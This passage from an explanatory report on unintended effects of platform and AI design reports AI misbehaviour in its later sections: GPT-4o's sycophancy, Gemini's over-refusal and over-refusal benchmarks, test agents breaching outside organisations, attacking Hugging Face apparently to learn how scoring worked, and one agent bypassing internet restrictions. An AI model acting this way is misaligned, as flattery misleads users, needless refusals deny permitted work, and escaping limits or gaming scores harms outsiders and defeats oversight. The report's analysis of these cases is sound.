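Meta replied that its new tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 per cent more violations, and that older tools had made all five bans the *Times* asked about. If these figures are right, they matter because the new tools catch more violations without making more mistakes. But the figures are Meta's own, and they don't give the total number of mistakes. In the earlier example, 13 per cent fewer wrongful removals would still leave about 869,000 a day. If AI made twice as many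 decisions as the staff did, total mistakes would rise by 74 per cent even though each decision was more reliable. The average error rate can also fall while the rate for one dialect or community rises.

It is unclear whether the bans fall more heavily on some groups. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports that they often hit queer and progressive accounts and that critics accuse Meta of censorship. Meta apologised in October 2026 for suspending the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against Donald Trump. Without a count of bans across all kinds of account, such cases can't show whether the cause is political bias or a high error rate that affects everybody. Some disputed bans also aren't automated. The next account ban that the Oversight Board chose to examine began with a human reviewer (*Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian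 Profile Case*, 2026).

The Board's June decision shows why Meta can't simply become more lenient. The banned account had more than 70,000 followers and had twice shown a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta did not review either post promptly and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she happened to know. The Board agreed that the permanent ban was right. New Mexico's attorney general also accuses Meta of doing too little against people who prey on children. Such failures can occur alongside mistaken bans because the same classifier can miss predators and wrongly flag innocent people.

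With a given classifier and number of reviewers, a platform can remove fewer legitimate posts only by missing more harmful ones, but a better classifier or more reviewers could reduce both errors. The Board asked platforms to let users explain their appeals in writing, tell them how automation was involved, and prioritize human review for borderline cases. Bans are far fewer than removals, so reviewing every ban by hand would cost much less than reviewing every flagged post, and a platform could suspend a dangerous account during the review.

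## How do users' responses to moderation weaken or reverse it?

When a platform removes people's posts, they learn something about the rule and can change their wording or move to another site. The error rates in the moderation examples don't account for these changes in what people post. Readers can also draw their own conclusions from what the platform leaves up.

Merton's point about public predictions applies here because a moderation rule rests on a prediction, for example that posts with a certain hashtag will encourage starvation. Once the platform acts on that prediction, people who want to post such material have a reason to drop the hashtag. Publishers adapted to Facebook's ranking by producing more of what it promoted, whereas these users try to avoid the features that moderation targets.

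A published forecast can still come true if people react to it continuously, but evasion can be abrupt, and then there may be no forecast that comes true. Suppose a platform forecasts the percentage of harmful posts that will use a word's standard spelling, and blocks that spelling if the forecast is at least 50 per cent. If the platform blocks the spelling, 10 per cent of harmful posts use it; otherwise, 90 per cent do. Any forecast of 50 per cent or more therefore leads to 10 per cent, and any lower forecast leads to 90 per cent, so every possible forecast is wrong.

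Evasion by itself only reduces the benefit of moderation. If everyone evades a rule perfectly, harm returns to its previous level. The rule backfires only if it leaves things worse than they were before.

### New spellings for blocked words

Instagram tried to make pro-eating-disorder posts harder to find by restricting the hashtags that led to them. Users responded by misspelling the tags, for example as "#thyghgapp". Stevie Chancellor and others at Georgia Tech found that posts under such variants mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the larger community of people with eating disorders, according to the university's summary of their study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016).

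Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, examined spelling in more than two million Instagram posts from a pro-eating-disorder community and found that variants became more frequent over time. The tags in the title show how spellings can drift, with one change from the original in the second tag and two in the third.

A list of blocked words can't keep up with the ways users respell them. Changing one letter of "anorexia" gives 8 × 25 = 200 possible spellings, and changing two gives 17,500. Readers will recognise many of them. The platform could also block similar spellings, but blocking every word one letter away from "thin" would block "then" and "this". People can also choose a substitute that doesn't resemble the original. On TikTok and elsewhere, many now write "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide", including people who are trying to help others.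 Unlike a blocklist, a language model can often infer what such a word means from its context, but it may still miss a new code that only a small group understands.

New spellings clearly weaken a block. According to Georgia Tech's headline, banning words even makes things worse. This is plausible because distinctive language, as Stewart and colleagues note, helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders, and the block may have given members a private code to share.

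But the difference in content could also arise without anyone getting worse. In a hypothetical community, 10 per cent of 800 mildly affected people and 40 per cent of 200 severely affected people post about self-harm, which makes 160 people in 1,000, or 16 per cent. If 600 of the first group and 40 of the second give up after the block, and the rest post as before, 84 of the remaining 360 post about self-harm, or 23 per cent. The posts under the new spellings look worse on average, although no one has changed and the number of people posting about self-harm has almost halved.

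To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after the block. They would also have to count those who searched for the old tag, found nothing and lost interest, because deterring these people is the policy's main benefit and they leave no posts under the new spellings. The evidence therefore shows that users got around the restriction, including some of the most vulnerable, but not that the restriction made them more ill.

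Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and putting links to sources of help on the pages they lead to, or having the search box suggest recovery-related terms. Either change would give users less reason to invent new spellings and let the platform keep reaching people through the old ones.

### Moving to another site

When a platform bans a whole community, its members may set up elsewhere. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied two such cases in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* The discussion site Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who believed their looks would keep them lonely, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. Each community moved to its own website. The researchers used more than six million posts to compare the 120 days before each measure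 with the 120 days after.

| | r/The_Donald and its new site | r/Incels and its new site |
|---|---|---|
| People who posted, before and after | 80,002 → 38,510 | 18,088 → 2,270 |
| Average posts per person, before and after | 37 → 73 | 20 → 181 |
| Drop in daily posts at the move | 55% | 73% |

The last row comes from fitting a straight line to the daily counts on each side of the move:

yₜ = α₀ + β₀t + αiₜ + βiₜt

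Here yₜ is the number of posts on day t, with days counted from the move, and iₜ is 0 before the move and 1 after it. The coefficient α is the sudden jump or drop, and β is the change in the daily trend. The researchers left out the 15 days on either side of the move, when activity was erratic. They expressed the drop as a percentage of the average before the move.

In the Trump community, daily posts initially fell by about 14,400 (α), then gained about 121 per day relative to the earlier trend (β), so the fitted line returned to its old course after roughly 120 days. Much of that recovery followed the killing of George Floyd on 25 May 2020. When the researchers excluded the days after 24 May, the upward trend disappeared. The new site had not been growing steadily, but it could still draw many users when there was contentious news.

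The percentages in the table therefore describe the moment of the move better than the four months after it. Over the full period, the researchers collected only about 10 per cent fewer posts from the new Trump site than they had from Reddit. They collected about 15 per cent more from the new Incels site, partly because the community was already growing before the ban and kept growing on the new site. These totals are rough because the Reddit data has gaps. The communities had clearly lost a large share of their members, but those who stayed posted so much that the number of posts fell much less.

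Average activity could have risen after the move because people posted more or because the most active people were the ones who moved. Unlike in the Instagram case, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had the data to check. They found 8,651 usernames that appeared on both Trump sites and 286 that appeared on both Incels sites, and treated each as one person. These people had posted far more on Reddit than the average member, but their posting fell after the move, typically by 43 per cent in the Trump community and 31 per cent in the Incels community. The higher average therefore came mainly from casual members dropping out. The heaviest posters cut back most, to about a quarter of their earlier output, which the researchers took as a sign that the ban had not energised a dedicated core. This last finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because people chosen for an unusually busy period tend to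 post less in the next one anyway.

The same explanation can't account for the change in tone. The researchers used Google's Perspective classifier to measure what share of the posts mentioning a community's favourite targets, such as "leftists", were severely toxic. When the Trump community moved, this share rose by 42 per cent of its earlier average. Among matched users who had written at least one toxic post both before and after the move, the toxic share of posts rose by about 32 per cent. They also used words such as "we" and "us" 20 per cent more, which the researchers took as a sign that they identified more strongly with the group. In the Incels community, toxicity did not change significantly, although matched users wrote somewhat more hostile words.

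This is the best evidence that a ban can make some people worse, but it can be interpreted in two ways. Members of the Trump community may have become more radical in each other's company, or they may have held the same views all along and started expressing them once Reddit's rules no longer applied. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, attributing the rise to the loss of platform moderation. The comparison of matched users also leaves out anyone who stopped writing toxic posts altogether, which probably exaggerates the increase.

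Even for the Trump community, it isn't clear whether total harm rose. If the 42 per cent increase applied to all posts, and the number of posts fell by 55 per cent, toxic posts would have fallen by 36 per cent at the time of the move. The number of posts fell much less over the whole period, so that reduction could have disappeared. But only about half as many people were posting, and the community had more difficulty attracting newcomers than it did on Reddit, where people can easily find popular forums by chance.

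Facebook had better results with a different kind of ban. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied six occasions on which the company removed known members of banned hate organisations. On average, the organisations' audiences then consumed and produced less hateful content. The people closest to the removed members showed signs of a backlash, according to a fuller version of the abstract, but only in the short term. Both researchers worked at Meta, and they measured behaviour on Facebook, so they would have counted someone who became angrier on another site as a success. Still, the bans did not, on average, provoke the people who remained. Similarly, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report that users who stayed on Reddit after its 2015 bans used much less hate speech.

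When a site shuts down, growth on similar sites can offset the lost activity. Parler, a small social network popular with the American right, was offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, followed 112,705 people through panels that recorded their use of mainstream and fringe sites. Rivals such as Gab and Rumble gained users while Parler was down. In its summary of the study, the Computational Social Science Lab's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* reports that this growth almost exactly offset the fall on Parler. The shutdown therefore did little to reduce fringe activity overall, but time spent on such sites doesn't show whether people became more extreme.

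The difference is probably due to what each ban left in place. Facebook removed the leaders but kept the audience, whose friends and groups were still on the site. Parler's users lost the entire site, had already shown that they were willing to use a fringe network, and had others to choose from. HackerNoon's *how hard is it to deplatform online hate communities* describes an intermediate case, a campaign to force a single hate forum offline. The forum had outages for several weeks and then returned with about half its former activity. Roughly 87 per cent of its casual users left, while half the core members remained engaged. The attention also drew newcomers, who became more toxic during their first few weeks.

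Bans may also make users more loyal to the site they move to without changing what they post there. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, compared people whom Twitter had banned with people who used both Twitter and Gettr, a rival network. On Gettr, the two groups posted similar content, but the banned users were more likely to stay. The type of community may matter too. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) compared communities that Reddit had banned and reached the conclusion in their title, *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (2025) describes researchers as still divided over whether bans work.

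On this evidence, migration usually reduces the benefit of a ban, and in Parler's case it removed nearly all of the benefit. A ban may make the minority who move more harmful, especially if they move to a site without effective moderation, but nobody has shown that they do more harm in total than the community did before the ban.

The timing of a ban affects how many users follow the community to a new site. Reddit restricted the visibility of r/The_Donald in June 2019, a measure it uses partly as a warning to reform. Over the following months, the moderators built a replacement site and advertised it at the top of the forum. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that a platform intending to ban a community should do so before the community grows large enough to move. But an early ban leaves the platform less time to find out whether the community would have reformed, and less evidence that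 it deserved the ban.

### What readers infer from a missing label

A platform can leave a false story up with a warning instead of removing it. After the 2016 American election, Facebook began marking some stories as "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Fact-checkers can examine only a small share of what people post, so most false stories carry no warning. A reader may take the missing warning to mean that someone has checked the story and found it true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named and tested this effect in *The Implied Truth Effect*.

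Their theoretical model shows that even a perfectly rational reader would make some inference of this kind. In a simplified version, fact-checkers never make mistakes and label every false story they check. Let t be the probability a reader gives to a headline being true before looking for a label, and k the share of headlines the reader thinks someone has checked. Then, by Bayes' rule,

belief in an unlabelled headline = t / [t + (1 − t)(1 − k)]

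A reader might initially think a headline has a 50 per cent chance of being true. A missing label raises that to only 53 per cent if the reader thinks fact-checkers examine 10 per cent of headlines, but to 80 per cent if the reader thinks they examine 75 per cent.

The model also shows when labels would backfire. A labelled headline loses all credibility, so average belief in false headlines is the formula above multiplied by the share that have no label. This average exceeds t only if the share of false headlines with labels is below k(1 − t). For a reader who starts at 50 per cent and believes half of all headlines have been checked, labels backfire if they cover less than a quarter of the false ones. A reader who knows the true coverage is always better off with labels, so in this version of the model labels backfire only if readers overestimate how much the fact-checkers do.

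In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, on a scale later converted to run from 0 to 1. Without labels, false headlines scored 0.220 on average. When half of them carried Facebook's "disputed" warning, the average fell to 0.187 for those with the warning and rose to 0.229 for those without it. Both effects were small, perhaps because the warning was easy to overlook.

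In the second experiment, 1,568 people who sometimes shared political content said which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw no labels. A second group saw a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture on three-quarters of the false headlines, and a third group also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones. The table gives the percentage of headlines each group would have considered sharing.

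| | No labels | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline with a label | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headline without a label | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headline with a label | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headline without a label | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

In the middle column, sharing fell by 13.7 percentage points for false headlines with a warning and rose by 6.4 points for those without one. Because three-quarters of the false headlines carried a warning, average sharing across all of them fell from 29.8 to about 21 per cent. The warnings therefore worked in the experiment, although the implied truth effect reduced their benefit.

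If both effects stayed the same size at lower coverage, the labels would increase the sharing of false headlines overall whenever they covered fewer than 6.4 / (6.4 + 13.7), or 32 per cent, of them. The accuracy ratings from the first experiment give a break-even point of about 21 per cent. Delays in labelling reduce the share of views that carry a label. A leaked email from 2017 indicated that Facebook took more than three days to label a story after fact-checkers had disputed it. If half of a story's readers see it before the label arrives, labelling 50 per cent of false stories covers only 25 per cent of the views. By the second experiment's figures, sharing would then rise by about 1.4 points instead of falling by 3.7.

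However, the assumption that both effects stay the same size is doubtful. Pennycook and colleagues told participants in the second experiment that 75 per cent of the headlines had been fact-checked. Someone who believes that has good reason to trust an unlabelled headline, and 38 per cent of the "FALSE" only group said they thought such headlines had been verified. The researchers acknowledge that Facebook users who know fact-checkers see only a fraction of posts should infer less from a missing label. The participants were also paid online workers answering hypothetical questions about headlines, although other research has found that such answers correlate well with what people share on Twitter.

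Adding "TRUE" labels removed the effect, as the model predicted. People became slightly less willing to share unlabelled false headlines than they were when no headlines had labels, and only 16 per cent still thought that unlabelled headlines had passed a check. But sharing of unlabelled true headlines also fell, from 40.9 to 35.2 per cent. On a real platform, that would reduce the sharing of accurate stories that nobody had checked yet, such as reports from small local newspapers.

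Neither experiment found the backfire that critics of labels had most often predicted, in which partisans believe a story more firmly because a fact-checker has rejected it. Warnings reduced sharing of false headlines more when the headlines suited the reader's politics (from 33.7 to 16.7 per cent) than when they did not (from 26.0 to 14.7 per cent). Some earlier studies had reported a backfire, but Pennycook and colleagues cite several later ones that did not find it.

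Of these measures, labels have the clearest mechanism for backfiring, because a warning on one post can mislead readers about another that the platform never checked. They are also the easiest to correct. A platform can count how many false stories it labels and ask readers how many they think it checks. If readers guess too high, the platform can tell them that most posts have not been checked. The model predicts that this would shrink the effect without penalising accurate stories the way "TRUE" labels did.

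## Have chatbots and AI agents shown the same pattern?

Unlike feeds and moderation software, which act on what other people have written, a chatbot writes its own answers. Its developer still has to decide which answers to reward and can choose a poor measure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them even when doing so was inaccurate or against their interests. OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

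### How a thumbs-up came to reward flattery

OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had aimed for a default personality that felt more intuitive and effective across a variety of tasks. On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes the training.

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it to imitate good responses written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them by several "reward signals", and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. As with Facebook's points for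 comments and reactions, the company decides how much each signal counts.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something was wrong with the answer. But people may also give a thumbs-up because an answer praised them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes in the update, including some to the chatbot's memory of past conversations, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

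An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. A user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Each answer's total reward is a weighted average of its two scores.

| Weight on user feedback | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
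| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher once feedback has more than a third of the weight. If two training changes each shift 0.2 of the weight towards whatever users find agreeable, the frank answer stays ahead when each change is tested separately, but not when they are combined. OpenAI similarly reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually, though it called its explanation an early assessment and did not give the actual weights.

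### What the tests had shown

OpenAI had taken care in testing the new model, and the results of its offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. None of the tests it used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec.

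A small number of users then tried the model. Four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* report syndicated in *Khaleej Times*, said that these users liked the new version's answers better and were likelier to return every day. OpenAI's trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among their measures. The company was therefore checking the model partly against the same kind of evidence that had helped train it, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would pass.

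The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some of them thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But The Decoder, summarising the *Times* report, writes that the team found the model too sycophantic and that management approved it anyway to prioritise engagement. In both accounts, OpenAI had a warning from its own experts and gave more weight to users' approval, a decision the company later described as "the wrong call".

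OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The cause is clearer than it was for Facebook's feed, because little else about ChatGPT or its users can have changed in four days. But The Decoder reports that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy, so the update made an existing tendency worse.

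### What sycophantic answers do to people

Milder sycophancy is common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models on more than 11,000 questions and statements about actions people had taken or were considering. On average, the models endorsed the user's action 49 per cent more often than people did. The test included 2,000 personal disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these disputes.

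In the most realistic of the experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who received the endorsement felt about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers as better and trusted it more. In related experiments with imagined conflicts, the effect on people's judgement was about the same whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and whether they thought a person or an AI had written it.

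These experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. The one-point difference therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral version. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day or did not talk to one at all. People with the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real social life than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others. The difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory. They suggest that the sycophantic chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as their friends and families did, so conversation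 with real people compared less favourably.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compares decisions people made after talking to a sycophantic chatbot with decisions made without one. The study gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to the chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet it moved people away from their first inclination, and the gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with those who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the gap to grow.

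Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect, but people still ended up no further apart than those who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann think that even a flattering chatbot raises enough points people had overlooked to outweigh the flattery. On tasks with a correct answer, ordinary chatbot advice made people more accurate.

This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' findings, because a flattering adviser can be better than no adviser but still worse than a frank one. The subject probably matters too. A chatbot can add facts to an investment decision, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account, and it tends to agree with the user.

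The evidence on what users prefer is mixed. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of chatbot, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) offer a way to reconcile these results. They gave one model different instructions and measured its accuracy on factual questions when a user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer. It scored 82 per cent when told to put accuracy before agreement, 60 per cent with no special instructions, and 9 per cent when told to agree almost no matter what. People who discussed policy or worked on emails with these versions rated the accurate one as less respectful and less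 satisfying than the others. But they did not rate the most sycophantic version significantly higher than the one with no special instructions.

If that holds generally, training on user ratings penalises frankness without rewarding unlimited flattery. Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their final writing. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

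Some of this was known before OpenAI's update. Naveed and Fain cite work by Sharma and colleagues, presented at a conference in 2024, which found that people can give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, even when those answers are no more truthful. A designer who had read it could have predicted the direction of the change in GPT-4o, though not necessarily its size.

### Users who wanted the model back

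OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat behavioural faults as a reason to block a launch. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users were distraught. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days that month. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users objected most to having no choice. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

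The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of the protesters' reasons than of how many people agreed. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified a much larger set of about 57,000 posts and found that 30 per cent concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o or their view of how OpenAI had treated them. Another 10 per cent concerned users' rights and AI governance.

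OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, when only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day. By then people had to select the model themselves, so the figure leaves out anyone who had liked it as the default. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users that month, so 0.1 per cent could be about 900,000 people.

The protest influenced later models. OpenAI says that users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendlier style. OpenAI was again using users' approval to guide its design, although choosing a style in the settings takes more thought than clicking on a single answer. So far, competition has not made chatbots steadily more flattering, as some had feared. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards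 greater sycophancy.

GPT-4o is also the subject of lawsuits. In October 2026 the parents of a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that the model encouraged her to stop taking her medication and hide this from her doctors, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). She died the day before OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. The allegations are unproven, as IBTimes UK notes in *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. They concern the model that OpenAI kept in service after withdrawing the April update, so the withdrawal did not settle whether GPT-4o was safe to rely on.

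### Google's correction that went too far

Image generators learn from existing pictures, so without correction they tend to reproduce stereotypes, for example by drawing most doctors as white men. To avoid this, Google had tuned its chatbot Gemini to show a range of people when it introduced the ability to draw them in February 2024. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 then received pictures of Black and Asian people in uniform. Google suspended Gemini's ability to draw people about three weeks after launch.

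Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people because it has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

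Google itself traced the pictures to its tuning. Raghavan did not describe the tests the company ran before launch, so it is less clear how much care it had taken. Trying a few dozen historical requests would have exposed the first fault with little effort. In Merton's terms, the designers attended to one influence on the result, the bias in the training pictures, and neglected another, what the user had asked for. The result was perverse as well as false, because a measure meant to represent minorities fairly led the feature to draw them as soldiers of a regime that persecuted them. Google brought the feature back in August 2024 with a newer image model, at first only for paying users.

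When a chatbot refuses a harmless request, it makes the same kind of error as a false positive in moderation. XSTest, a test that Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, measures this with 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. It also includes 200 prompts that a model should refuse, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless prompts alone. In 2024, Cui and colleagues built a much larger test, OR-Bench, with 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. They found that models that refused more of the truly harmful requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too, much as a stricter moderation threshold catches more harmful posts but also more harmless ones.

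These tests use difficult prompts on purpose, so their refusal rates are higher than typical users see. If a model refuses 20 per cent of the test prompts, and 1 per cent of ordinary harmless requests are similarly ambiguous, it would refuse 0.2 per cent of harmless requests, assuming it refuses no others. It would still refuse two million harmless requests a day if it received a billion.

Developers have not solved the problem. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, it said it was still working to fix "unnecessary refusals" and "overly cautious or preachy responses."

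### Safety tests that harmed outsiders

Developers test whether their models can break into computer systems to learn how dangerous they are before release. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that code from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

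Ten days earlier, OpenAI had concluded that its own agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were probably behind an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its findings in August in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack.

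These tests had a protective aim, and investigators traced the breaches to the models being tested, so neither the purpose nor the cause is much in dispute. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, which implies that it knew what they might do outside the test, but it evidently did not expect the isolation to fail.

Anthropic's case fits the pattern less well than GPT-4o or Gemini because it involved a misconfigured test, which Merton would class as an error in execution. If Anthropic had configured its tests as planned, the three organisations would presumably have been unaffected. In the other two cases, the harm came from the design itself, since OpenAI's training did reward what users liked and Google's tuning did produce a range of people.

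The attack on Hugging Face is closer to the other cases. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, so the measure had become a target, as Facebook's points did for publishers. The agents' pursuit of a good score harmed a company that had no part in the test.

Both developers stopped some of their work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Halting the tests protects outsiders but leaves the developer knowing less about how dangerous its models are.

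OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. But on 20 September an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. A failure that recurs after the developer strengthens its controls is harder to attribute to one wrong setting.

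## Were these harms unforeseen, or foreseen and accepted?

People who call a harm unintended usually mean that the designers had good aims and did not know what would happen. In some of these cases the company did know, at least later on. A company that releases a feature without foreseeing its harms has to decide whether to keep it once evidence of harm arrives, and if it keeps the feature unchanged, the harm that follows is foreseen. De Zwart's table is therefore easier to apply to single decisions than to whole products.

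### What Facebook's staff knew, and when

Facebook's decisions are the easiest to assign dates to because of the leaked documents. This chronology combines reporting by Merrill and Oremus with reporting by Hagey and Horwitz.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Undated, before the 2019 findings | An employee warns that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replies, "It's possible." |
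| Summer 2018 | Repeated surveys find that many users think their feeds have got worse. |
| April 2019 | Researchers report that political parties have turned negative. A data scientist proposes limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original poster. |
| From July 2019 | Staff propose counting several emoji as no more than a like. Facebook drops a plan to do this worldwide at the last minute. |
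| Late 2019 | Staff again propose devaluing "angry", and one suggests removing the button. The weights stay. |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook stops boosting civic and health posts for the interaction they may produce when reshared. Zuckerberg resists extending the change to other subjects. |
| September 2020 | Facebook cuts the weight of "angry" to zero. |

The first warning was vague, and because it has no published date, it isn't clear whether the people who set the weights had read it. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. That account is believable for January 2018, and it describes ignorance in Merton's sense. It is not believable for late 2019, when Facebook's data scientists had linked the "angry" reaction to misinformation and its researchers had heard from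 the parties.

Facebook refused the two main fixes for different reasons. The emoji proposal required executives to accept that some emotions should count for less than others, and a staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution" had prevailed. One employee had defended anger as a "core human emotion", and another thought posts that made people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. The dispute was about neutrality, which is close to what Merton called basic values.

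The reshare proposal failed because it might have reduced interaction. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, briefed Zuckerberg in April 2020 and wrote afterwards that he was willing to test a broader change, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The memo is her account of the conversation, and "material" leaves room for a small loss. Even so, it describes a chief executive who had heard about a harm and limited how much interaction he would give up to reduce it. Of the documents from the episode, the memo most closely fits de Zwart's upper right cell, where the actor expects a result but does not want it. Nearly a year and a half after the briefing, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

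Live video followed a similar course. Facebook tended to give very high weights to features it wanted people to adopt, up to 600 for live video. According to an internal document, the high weight had helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook capped the weight at 60 only after the Capitol riot of January 2021, as one of several safety measures it had earlier undone.

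### Where the other decisions belong

The evidence about other companies is thinner and comes largely from their own statements, so some of these placements are tentative.

| Decision | What the designers knew | Place in de Zwart's table |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook launches MSI, 2018 | Goading users into commenting was a known trick, but the response of parties and publishers was not known | Mostly unanticipated |
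| Facebook keeps the weights, late 2019 | Its own researchers had described the harm | Anticipated, not wanted |
| YouTube adopts watch time, 2012 | No published evidence that staff expected extreme videos to benefit | Probably unanticipated |
| YouTube lets software remove videos unchecked, 2020 | It announced beforehand that wrongful removals might rise | Anticipated, not wanted |
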